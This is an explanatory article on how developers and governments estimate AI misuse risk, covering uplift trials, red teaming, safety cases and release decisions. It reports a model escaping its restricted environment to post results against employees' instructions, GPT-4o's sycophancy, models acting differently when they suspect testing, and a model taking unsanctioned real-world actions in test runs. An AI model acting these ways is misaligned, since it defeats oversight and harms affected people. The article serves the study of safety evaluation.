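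OpenAI says the method also can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, which could still mean up to 50 times a day for the assistant. Outside researchers can use the same method on public conversations, but less accurately. When Williams and colleagues tried it with WildChat, the average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold, and the method picked the better of two models 64 percent of the time.

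Live use also reveals failures that nobody thought to test for, as OpenAI found with an excessively flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes another case, involving a model that could work alone for very long periods. Employees told it to post some results only on the company's internal messaging service. The task's public instructions called for posting them on a public website, and the model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment so that it could post them there. Earlier models had given up when they hit the restriction.

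OpenAI's existing tests hadn't captured such behaviour. The company suspended internal access, wrote new tests based on the failures and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions. When it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access. The replay is good evidence that the safeguards work on known kinds of failure, but weaker evidence that they will work on new kinds.

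### Trends in attacks

A developer's records don't include what happens to the victims of misuse, so governments also look for trends in attacks. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were combining automated hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. As reported, the statement gives no counts, so it supports the claim that these attacks increased but not an estimate of their rate.

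Three weeks earlier, Martin (2026) had reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts hadn't yet observed a rise in attacks to match the rise in newly discovered software flaws. The two statements may refer to different things, but they suggest how long a real change can take to become visible. The agency also said that attacks with the new tools are noisy and easy to detect. If so, AI-assisted attacks may be overrepresented among the attacks that victims notice, and if later tools are quieter, the number of detected attacks could fall while the actual number rises.

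Incidents in the UK were also rising before the autumn. CPO Magazine's *UK NCSC Annual Report* gives 204 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2025, more than double the year before. Any later rise might have had the same causes.

The table shows how many reports of unauthorised access to personal data Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, received in 2026. The counts come from its *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向*, and the daily averages were added here.

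| Period | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| October 1–16 | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily average rose fivefold between September and October, which is too large a jump to be chance. But these are reports, and the number of reports is

reports = attacks × share discovered × share reported × reports per attack.

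Companies must report a breach within three to five days of discovering it, so the figures reflect when breaches are discovered, which may be long after the attack. News of large breaches could prompt other companies to check their systems. If the number of attacks doubled, the share discovered rose by a quarter, and the number of reports per attack doubled, total reports would rise fivefold.

The number of reports per attack may well have risen. The commission notes that a company and the contractor handling its data may both report the same event. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes one attack on a service provider in November that led to breaches affecting about 2,200 companies. If two attacks on smaller providers had each led 300 clients to report in early October, they would account for 600 of the 830 reports. The remaining 230 would be about 14 a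 day, still more than in September but by much less. The commission also calls its counts preliminary and excludes reports made through other regulators, including those from finance and telecommunications firms.

The commission's table doesn't mention AI. *Double Trouble* (2026), a Nippon.com article about the same figures, begins by describing many of the attacks as powered by AI tools. It later says, more cautiously, that many of the breaches "are thought to be" the work of people using such tools, and gives no number.

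### Attributing a rise to AI

To find out whether AI caused the rise, investigators would first need to count separate attacks by the date they happened. They would then check a random sample from before and after the rise for signs of AI use, by the same standard. If they looked for AI only in the recent attacks, its use would seem new even if it wasn't.

Reports of misaddressed emails containing personal data would also be a useful comparison. If companies had simply become more willing to report incidents, these reports should have risen along with reports of hacking. A rise only in hacking reports would be poorly explained by greater willingness to report. It still wouldn't establish that AI was responsible, because a new criminal group or a newly discovered flaw in popular software could have the same effect. Evidence that attacks rose soonest where the new tools spread soonest would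 strengthen the case that AI was responsible.

Even a confirmed count of AI-assisted attacks can include attacks that would have happened without AI. Suppose attacks rise from 100 to 300 a month, and investigators find that 200 of the 300 involved AI. If the attackers would have carried out 80 of those 200 by hand, AI added 120 attacks, and the remaining 80 of the increase had another cause. The NCSC's statement is consistent with both kinds of AI-assisted attack, since the agency said that attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses but were working faster and more cheaply.

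Attributing attacks to a particular AI system is even harder. A developer can compare its account records with the times and targets of known attacks, and an investigator may recover the attacker's files. But an attacker who runs an open model on a private computer leaves no records with a developer, and one who buys access from an illegal reseller may appear in the developer's records only under the reseller's account.

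Suppose investigators nevertheless trace 50 of the 200 AI-assisted attacks to one company's model. If the attackers could have carried out 45 of them just as well with an open model, the company's model added five attacks a month.

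## Combining the evidence into an estimate of added risk

No single kind of evidence is enough to estimate how much harm a system adds. Red teaming and classifier tests help to estimate how often forbidden replies get through, and uplift trials estimate how much such help improves people's chances, but neither measures how many people try to cause harm. To estimate added harm, somebody has to join these pieces:

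added harmful successes = attempts × share that get past safeguards × (success rate with the system − success rate without it).

Here, an attempt means a whole project, such as a fraud, not a single request to a chatbot. The formula assumes that people whom the safeguards stop do as well as they would have without the system.

| Term | Evidence that informs it |
|---|---|
| Attempts | None from testing AI systems |
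| Share that get past safeguards | Red teaming, refusal benchmarks and classifier accuracy reports |
| Success rate with the system | The AI group in an uplift trial and, less directly, knowledge benchmarks |
| Success rate without it | The control group in an uplift trial |

Estimates of the number of attempts come from past cases, intelligence and expert judgement. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) rates the available evidence for each term in a similar formula. It gives a low rating to the evidence on how many people would try, because experts disagree and any better data may be secret. A developer can count the accounts it catches asking for dangerous help, but that count includes people who are only curious and leaves out everyone the developer misses.

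The evidence on safeguards also needs converting to a per-project estimate, because red teams usually report results per request or per session, and a project may need many answers.

### A worked example

Suppose people make 200 attempts a year at some serious crime, 10 percent of them get past the assistant's safeguards, and 1 percent would succeed without AI. All three numbers are invented. For the effect of AI, take the multiplier of 1.42 that Hong and colleagues estimated from Active Site's laboratory trial. The success rate for the 20 attempts that get past the safeguards rises from 1 to 1.42 percent, so the system adds

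200 × 0.10 × (0.0142 − 0.01) = 0.084 successes a year,

or about one every 12 years. The trial's 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, and the number of attempts could easily be ten times lower or higher.

| Attempts a year | Multiplier 0.74 | Multiplier 1.42 | Multiplier 2.62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.005 | 0.008 | 0.03 |
| 200 | −0.05 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 2,000 | −0.5 | 0.84 | 3.2 |

A larger trial would narrow the range across each row, but no trial of any size would help to choose between the rows.

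The relative increase doesn't depend on the number of attempts. With a multiplier of 1.42, successes rise by 4.2 percent whether people make 20 attempts or 2,000. A developer can therefore estimate the percentage increase without knowing how many criminals there are, but a government weighing the harm against the system's benefits needs the absolute increase.

The estimate also assumes that AI multiplies the success rate rather than adding a fixed number of percentage points to it. In the trial, 6.6 percent of the internet group completed the core tasks, and multiplying that rate by 1.42 would add about 2.8 points. Adding 2.8 points to the 1 percent rate assumed here would mean 0.55 extra successes a year instead of 0.08. The 1 percent rate is also hard to establish. Experts cited by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) noted that uncertain biological data and skills learned only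 through practice make credible baselines difficult to set.

### Severity, deterrence and other systems

Like most attack success rates, the formula leaves out severity. Multiplying by the average harm per success fixes this only if AI doesn't change that average. AI might raise it by helping people attempt something worse.

The formula also holds the number of attempts fixed. If the assistant makes the crime look easier and attempts rise from 200 to 220, the system adds about 0.29 successes a year at the same success rates. That is more than three times the original estimate, and most of the increase comes from people who never get past the safeguards. If fear of being reported instead lowers attempts to 180, the system prevents about 0.12 successes a year.

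Attackers can also switch to other systems. If they would otherwise have used an open-weight model that raises the success rate to 1.3 percent, the assistant adds only 0.024 successes a year. Better safeguards on the assistant would then do little for public safety, because the people those safeguards stopped would use the open model.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) includes severity by estimating the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the resulting harm. Starting from a baseline with little or no AI, nine security experts estimated how AI would change these values in one scenario. The researchers also tried using language models to make the estimates, and one expert checked the results for implausible values. The researchers then combined the estimates in a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a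 random value from each range to produce a range for the total. In the companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, experts judge what a given level of AI capability implies for each value, so a benchmark score can affect the estimate only through their judgment of what it means for attackers.

Righetti applies the same approach to epidemics that lone attackers cause deliberately. In the scenario, a future AI system can help with planning and, in a trial, raises the share of science graduates who complete a demanding laboratory task by 10 percentage points. Without further safeguards, the estimated chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15 percent to about 1 percent a year. The 90 percent ranges are very wide, at 0.02 to 1.4 percent without the system and 0.15 to 13 percent with it.

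Part of the rise comes from an assumption that no laboratory trial could test. Righetti assumes that better odds of success would persuade more people to try, and doubles the rate of attempts for everyone except trained biologists. Without the doubling, the risk with AI would be roughly 40 percent lower at the model's central values. Six experts and five expert forecasters reviewed the report and gave similar estimates, with medians rising from 0.1 percent to 0.6 percent. Their agreement is some reassurance, but it is weaker evidence than eleven independent estimates would be because they had read Righetti's analysis.

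### Safety cases

Anyone who combines numbers in a formula also has to justify using each one for the system in question. In a safety case, a developer sets out step by step why the evidence shows that a system is safe enough to use in a stated setting. Engineers have long written safety cases for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. For the imaginary assistant, the main claim might be that it adds fewer than five successful frauds a month. Supporting claims might be that the filters stop most fraudsters and that those who get past them gain little. A red-team result could be evidence for the claim about filters. The argument would explain why the red team's failure to get past the filters makes it likely that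 real fraudsters would fail too. When a system card lists test scores, readers often have to work out this reasoning themselves.

Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies, most of them about AI, and found three common weaknesses. Authors often claimed that a system was no worse than a baseline without setting a numerical limit or establishing that the baseline was safe. Many didn't specify whether their evidence was independent, recent or reproducible. At most 10 percent of the studies connected the claims to monitoring after release, so most of the arguments had no built-in way to detect that a safeguard had stopped working. The studies were collected in August 2025, so the review doesn't cover cases from the past year. Lee and colleagues propose a template that requires authors to state the baseline, the standard of evidence and the changes that would trigger a new assessment.

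### A misuse case built on an uplift model

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through a full case for a hypothetical developer whose model would be dangerous without safeguards. The main claim is that the guarded assistant keeps added risk below a set limit. It rests on three others:

- The assistant could add serious risk only by helping novices along one known route to harm.
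- With the safeguards and the developer's policies in place, that help keeps the risk below the limit.
- The safeguards will stay in place and remain effective.

To support the claim about safeguards, the developer pays a red team to get answers to a set of harmful requests and records how long the team takes to get each one. The developer doesn't ban red-team members who get caught, because that would cut the test short. Instead, it adds to the recorded time the time a real user would need to get a new account, which a separate team measures.

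An uplift model then converts the lost time into risk. For each situation,

risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the average damage per success, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after spending time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to spend. The added risk is the result with the guarded assistant minus the result with no assistant. (In the paper's formula for a world with no assistant, *p* is the success curve for the unguarded assistant, apparently by mistake.)

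Suppose a project takes 30 weeks without AI, 10 with an unguarded assistant and 20 with a guarded one, and everyone who keeps going long enough succeeds. Of 100 people who start, 20 would keep going for at least 10 weeks, 8 for at least 20 and 4 for at least 30. The unguarded assistant adds 16 successes and the guarded one adds 4, so the safeguards prevent three quarters of the added successes even though anyone patient enough can get past them. Counting the delay that safeguards cause is more realistic than sorting attempts into those that get past safeguards and those that don't.

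The red team keeps working after release, and the developer promises to correct a dangerous deployment within a month. Clymer and colleagues simulated a jailbreak that suddenly appears and defeats all the safeguards. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to exceed the limit, because novices still needed time to finish their projects. They acknowledge that this approach is hard to use for harms that take only a few days or a few requests.

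The evidence is strongest for claims about the red team. An auditor could check that its members are skilled, earn large rewards for success and own no shares in the company. The case relies mostly on expert assessment for the number of attempts, the damage and the success rates, and the evidence that these estimates are cautious is also expert assessment. The model also assumes a fixed number of attempts, so it has the same limitation as the simpler formula.

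The case also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it would in deployment. Clymer and colleagues gave two reasons for this in May 2025. One was that language models didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. Models now often recognise tests, so a developer would need new evidence for that claim. The other was that a model is unlikely to have goals that involve helping novices cause this kind of harm, and this reason doesn't depend on whether the model can recognise a test.

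A long argument can fail at any step. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a small part of a cybersecurity safety case with seven components, all of which must hold. If doubts about the components are independent, a reader must be 99.3 percent confident in each to be 95 percent confident in the conclusion. With 95 percent confidence in each, confidence in the conclusion is only about 70 percent.

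Barrett and colleagues used a method from Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who have since stopped recommending it for general use. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they explain that the method always gives very low confidence in the main claim, largely regardless of the argument. Multiplying confidence makes sense when every component is necessary, but when two pieces of evidence support the same claim in different ways, having both should raise confidence.

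### Clean results with a shared cause

How much a second piece of evidence should raise confidence depends on whether the same mistake could affect both pieces. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the techniques always fail in the same cases, all ten fail together 10 percent of the time, so nine of them add no protection.

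The same is true of tests. Suppose each test has a 20 percent chance of missing that a model is dangerous, and half of these misses have a cause that would affect every test, such as the model recognising that it is being tested or a shared judge failing to recognise the harm. The other half are independent.

| Clean tests in a row | Chance if all misses are independent | Chance with the shared cause |
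|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10.0% |

If the model was equally likely to be dangerous or safe before testing, and a safe model always passes, three clean results lower the probability of danger to 0.8 percent if the tests' misses are independent, but only to about 9 percent if they have the shared cause. Further tests of the same kind would barely lower the 9 percent figure. A test with a different weakness would help more. For example, if the automated judge is the concern, human experts could grade a sample of the replies.

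*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) studied this problem in conventional software, using a model of a system with evidence from testing and from a formal check against its specification. In one example, each kind of evidence alone left a 12 percent doubt about whether the system was reliable enough, and the two together left 4.5 percent. The second kind was therefore well worth having, but multiplying the doubts, which gives 1.4 percent, would have overstated its value because an error in the specification could also cause test results to be judged wrongly.

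Littlewood and Wright also found that a long run of clean results can lower confidence. In an extreme example, a reader's confidence that a system was reliable enough fell from 99.6 to 66.8 percent after 17,921 tests without a failure. The run was so long that a faulty judge had become a plausible explanation, and the probability that the judge was faulty rose from 0.6 to 47 percent. Littlewood and Wright searched for unusual cases like this and took no position on whether they arise in practice. Still, the result is another reason to try a test on a positive control first.

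### The case for and against numbers

Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain inputs, but argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. Anyone who thinks 200 attempts a year is too low can change the number and see how much the estimate changes. Describing risk only in words can hide such disagreements. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, where officials' different interpretations of "fair chance" contributed to the failure. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to put credible numbers on confidence, but concluded that trying can improve a safety case.

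Critics argue that numbers make guesses look like measurements. Bloomfield and Rushby recount that before the Challenger space shuttle disaster, engineers were seriously concerned about the seals in cold weather, but managers relied on risk estimates that were far too low. Righetti notes that experts using similar models of nuclear terrorism have reached very different conclusions.

Both arguments are sound, and which matters more depends on how people use the estimate. Suppose the assistant's developer has set a limit of 0.1 added successes a year. With 200 attempts and a multiplier of 1.42, the estimate is 0.084 and the system passes. With 240 attempts it fails, and nobody can estimate the number of attempts precisely enough to distinguish 200 from 240. The formula is more useful for deciding which safeguards to build than for deciding whether the system passes. Reducing the share of attempts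 that get past the safeguards from 10 to 1 percent would cut the estimate tenfold, whatever the number of attempts.

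## How developers use the evidence in release decisions

When developers decide whether to release a model, they usually have a few test results and a rule, written or unwritten, for what to do if the results are unclear. They seldom have an estimate of added risk. In several recent decisions, the rule mattered more than any single test result.

### Claude Opus 4 and the rule-out standard

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections against misuse for weapons, although it hadn't established that the model needed them. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy ties safeguards to capability thresholds, such as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, a model needs a higher level of protection if it reaches a threshold,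 or if the company has "not yet determined" that the model is far enough below it.

The most direct evidence was an uplift trial. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources. The others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans, and Anthropic published the average scores in the model's system card.

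| Group | Average score | Ratio to internet group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

In its threat analysis, Anthropic set the limit of acceptable risk at a ratio of 2.8 and counted 5 or more as significant added risk. It concluded that Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was too close to that limit to rule the danger out, although a developer who looked only at the averages could have called the model safe.

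That was the right reading of such a small trial. If the ± figures are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95 percent interval for the ratio is about 1.8 to 3.6 for Opus 4 and about 1.2 to 2.5 for Sonnet 4. Only Sonnet 4's interval is entirely below 2.8. The trial also scored written plans, and every participant made critical errors, so a ratio of 2.53 doesn't mean 2.53 times as many successful attacks.

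Anthropic's evidence justifies its decision because the company claimed only that it could not rule out danger. That needs much weaker support than a claim that the model is dangerous or that it is safe. Anthropic also said it could confidently rule out the next threshold, which concerns help to state weapons programmes. The red-team and benchmark results had to support that stronger claim.

A rule-out standard puts the burden of proof on whoever wants fewer protections. A small or careless trial rarely proves anything, so under this standard it leaves the developer having to add protections. The same trial would let the developer avoid them if protections were required only after danger had been proven. If Opus 4's true ratio were 2.53, Anthropic would have needed roughly 120 people in each group to show with 95 percent confidence that the ratio was below 2.8. Anthropic could instead add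 the protections, which cost less than a trial of that size and much less than not releasing the model.

The standard only works if the developer follows its own thresholds, and Anthropic didn't clearly do so with Sonnet 4. On two long virology tasks, it had decided that a score below 50 percent would help rule out danger and one above 80 percent would help establish it. Scores in between were supposed to lead to more evaluation. Sonnet 4's best scores in five attempts were 55 and 63.5 percent. Anthropic noted that both were below 80 percent and released the model with ordinary protections, though neither score was low enough to help rule out danger. It also had other grounds for release, since Deloitte's specialists found Sonnet 4 about as helpful as the previous model. But the uplift trial had used an earlier and probably weaker version of Sonnet 4.

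In August 2026, OpenAI faced a similar problem with the same burden of proof, but responded differently. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities.

### GPT-4o and the doubts of expert testers

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that turned out to be sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how this happened.

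Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small number of users and compares the results with those from the old version. But some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between the measurements and the testers' impressions, and it launched the update because of the users' reactions. It now says this was the wrong call.

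By Sunday, April 27, two days after the rollout finished, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a fault lasting a few days could reach many people.

The good results were little evidence about sycophancy, because none of OpenAI's launch tests tracked it. The A/B test measured approval, and since people often approve of flattery, a flattering model would do well on it. A larger A/B test would only have measured approval more precisely. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, which made testing whether users liked the result an even weaker check for sycophancy.

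The testers' doubts were vague, but they didn't depend on users' approval. Suppose experts voice such doubts before 60 percent of bad updates and 20 percent of good ones. If 10 percent of updates are bad, the doubts raise the probability that this one is bad to 25 percent. That might not justify cancelling the update, but it would easily justify taking another week to work out what felt wrong.

OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B results are good and the only evidence of a problem is a proxy measurement or a qualitative judgement. Previously, the safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users.

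### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's risk reports set out a fuller argument than a system card does. The August 2026 report is 186 pages long and covers three dangers: misalignment, in which a model has aims or tendencies its developers didn't intend; automated AI research; and chemical and biological weapons. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary, notes that the misalignment argument is the most formal of the three. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low.

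Anthropic built the argument from eight claims, including that its models probably can't do much harm without being noticed, that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, and that its models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. It supports the claim about undetected misalignment with four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, a review of how these models were trained, and tests of the models themselves.

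Based on the second and third lines of evidence, Anthropic rates hidden misalignment as only "somewhat unlikely". The four lines could also fail together, because a model that recognised tests and behaved well in them could make both the record of earlier models and the tests of current ones unreliable. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, points to another weakness the company disclosed, which is that training had exposed models' written reasoning to grading pressure. A model can learn to write reasoning that gets good grades, which makes innocent-looking reasoning weaker evidence of innocent aims.

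In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

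The most serious of these doubts is that Anthropic's methods might produce a verdict of "low" even if the risk were high. Suppose they would produce that verdict in 95 percent of cases where the risk is low and in 70 percent of cases where it is high. A reader who started out undecided should then lower the probability of high risk only from 50 to about 42 percent, so the report would be weak evidence for its conclusion even if the conclusion were true.

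The reason for judging a model safe also affects whether that judgment applies to later models. An argument from limited capabilities fails once the capabilities grow, just as biology tests stopped providing reassurance once models outscored experts. Good evidence about a model's aims might still apply, at least in part, to a successor trained in the same way. If METR is right, Anthropic has to make most of its case again for each stronger model.

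Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. Such a veto could keep the harshest reviews from the public, but it didn't prevent this review from being critical.

METR has previously assessed a report's argument separately from its conclusion. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 edition, METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion of very low risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August edition, METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already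 crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two August findings are consistent because an early warning is useful only if it comes while the risk is still low.

The report also covers a model that the public can't use, which Anthropic calls Model 2. Anthropic wrote that it had no plans to release the model, though it was using it heavily inside the company for coding and other work, as Axios reported. Withholding a model from the public removes the risk of outside misuse but not any risk from the model's own behaviour in the company's systems.

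Anthropic bases some of its risk ratings on comparison with a model it has already assessed. When it introduced Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Anthropic said the model had no new concerning alignment properties and was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had assessed as posing very low alignment risk. This is a sensible way to avoid repeating work, but any mistake in the assessment of Fable 5 carries over to the rating of Opus 5, and then to the rating of any model that Anthropic compares with Opus 5.

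### Claude Mythos 5.2 and the suspicion of being tested

In November 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low. It also reported that the model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and acknowledged that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

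The observed rate of bad behaviour in a test is

observed rate = *s* × *r*₁ + (1 − *s*) × *r*₂,

where *s* is the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, *r*₁ is the rate of bad behaviour in those runs and *r*₂ is the rate in the others. Suppose a model misbehaves in 3 percent of runs and suspects a test in 96 percent. If suspicion makes no difference, both rates are 3 percent. If the model always behaves well when it suspects a test, *r*₂ is 0.03 / 0.04, or 75 percent. The same test result is compatible with either.

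The second possibility is extreme, and considering that something might be a test is very different from believing it is one. Hsu and Arnesen's results for OpenAI's models show that the error can also be in the opposite direction. But the formula shows that a low rate of misbehaviour can establish little when the model suspects a test in nearly every run. The few runs in which it suspects nothing are then the most valuable, and a developer should report them separately.

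The low rating is therefore weaker the more it relies on tests the model could recognise. Evidence that the model couldn't do serious harm if it tried, or a record of good behaviour on real work inside the company, would still support it. A better test score than the previous model's would not, because the new model might only have become better at recognising tests.

### The pause on general release

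On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The pause is meant to ensure that safety and security measures keep pace with development, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In the essay announcing the pause, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that whether people can misuse a system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards "and how they test them".

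A pause is the strongest form of the rule-out standard, since the default is now no release at all. It is unclear what would end it. The company's separate delay in training its next model has a planned end date, but Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying it could last longer "if we are not satisfied" with progress by January. Outsiders can't check whether that condition is met, and the people who have to be satisfied work for a company that loses revenue while it waits.

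Filters keep up with a new model if they stop the added risk from rising. Under the formula for added risk, if the new model doubles the gain in attackers' success rate, the filters must halve the share of attempts that get through. Developers therefore need an uplift trial with the new model to set the target for the filters, because a target set for the old model would be too easy.

A red-team result could then show whether the filters meet the target. Suppose skilled attackers now find a serious weakness every 200 hours on average, and Anthropic sets a target of at least 2,000. If weaknesses turn up at random, the rule of three requires about 6,000 hours of attack without a find. If the attackers find one weakness, the requirement rises to about 9,500 hours in total, with no second find. The same attackers should also spend some time on the old filters, as a positive control. If they can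 no longer break those either, they have become less effective, and the new filters may be no improvement.

Three further conditions would guard against a misleading test result. The false alarm rate on real traffic has to stay tolerable. The filters have to run on every route to the model, including contractors' platforms. Anthropic would need to publish the target before seeing the results. A comparison with the best open-weight model would also be reasonable.

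### Recurring errors

Six mistakes threaten decisions of this kind. Some of these cases contain them, and others show how to avoid them.

The first mistake is to treat the discovery of a failure as evidence of how often it will happen. Three days after Fable 5's launch in June 2026, Anthropic suspended it and Mythos 5 to comply with a US order barring foreign nationals from using them. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic says it cut access to powerful AI models* reports that Anthropic understood the government to believe it had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Agencies in the department that issued the order had tested and approved the model days before its release, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). The discovery doesn't contradict the approval, since testers can miss a bypass that exists. But a working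 bypass doesn't establish how many people could use it or what they would gain. Nor does it provide evidence about Mythos 5, whose relevant safeguards Anthropic had already lifted for trusted partners, so the government would have needed another reason to include that model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company's bounty and other red-teaming found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks before Opus 4's launch. Anthropic avoided the mistake by treating them as faults to repair.

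When OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update, it took clean test results to mean there was no problem, but the tests didn't measure sycophancy. Anthropic avoided this mistake with Opus 4 by asking whether its trial could have ruled out the danger.

How often Mythos 5.2 misbehaves in tests does not establish how often it will misbehave in real use. Anthropic guards against this misreading by warning about the model's suspicion that it is being tested, but the "low" rating will reach more people than the warning.

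Treating a capability score as added risk in 2025 would have meant, oddly, that Claude Sonnet 3.7 also needed the stricter protections, because it had already beaten the expert average on the Virology Capabilities Test. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds that models have rapidly approached perfect scores on most of the public multiple-choice tests in this field. Anthropic declared the virology test saturated and gave weight to a trial that compared people with and without access to the model. Few other developers had such a trial. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one for Anthropic and none for six other developers, though it evidently leaves out OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4.

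Anthropic avoided treating a non-significant result as evidence of no effect when it interpreted a small laboratory pilot from 2024. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that, among the eight participants, those with Claude did no better than those with only the internet. If the groups were equal in size and each person simply passed or failed, only four passes against none would have been statistically significant. Both groups also did surprisingly well, which left little room for improvement. Anthropic concluded that the pilot was not strong evidence either way and helped pay for a larger study.

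The last mistake is to assume that the deployed system will behave like the tested model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs, or 21 percent. Those runs had open internet access and lacked the cyber safeguards that protect Fable 5, so the rate doesn't apply to Fable 5's customers. The Opus 4 trial also used a model without safeguards, but that was appropriate because its purpose was to decide whether the model needed them.

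### The developers' replies

Developers have answers to much of this, including that release decisions can't wait for better evidence. Anthropic points out that the closer a model is to a threshold, the longer it takes to establish whether the model has crossed it. If a company waited for certainty, the model would be obsolete before the trial was finished.

Weak evidence can justify a cautious, reversible action, but it is a poor reason to launch. Anthropic added protections to Opus 4 and said it might remove them if further tests showed they weren't needed. The GPT-4o update was one of a series of changes to the model's personality and helpfulness, so OpenAI would have lost very little by delaying it to investigate the testers' doubts.

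Another reply is that a crude proxy is acceptable if its errors are on the safe side. Writing a plan is easier than carrying it out, so Anthropic considered it cautious to apply much the same limit to a written trial as it would to a real attempt. Removing the safeguards was also cautious. Active Site's laboratory trial gives some support to this reply, because AI helped novices less with laboratory work than it typically does with written tasks. But a two-day planning trial also leaves out the weeks of failed experiments, when patient advice from an AI might help most. A developer that relies on a proxy's errors being on the safe side should test whether they are.

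Some evidence is dangerous to publish. Anthropic withheld details of its threat models to avoid encouraging anyone to try them, and it left some thresholds and results out of the system card. It gave its outside testers the complete assessment, which is a fair solution if they are free to say what they think of it.

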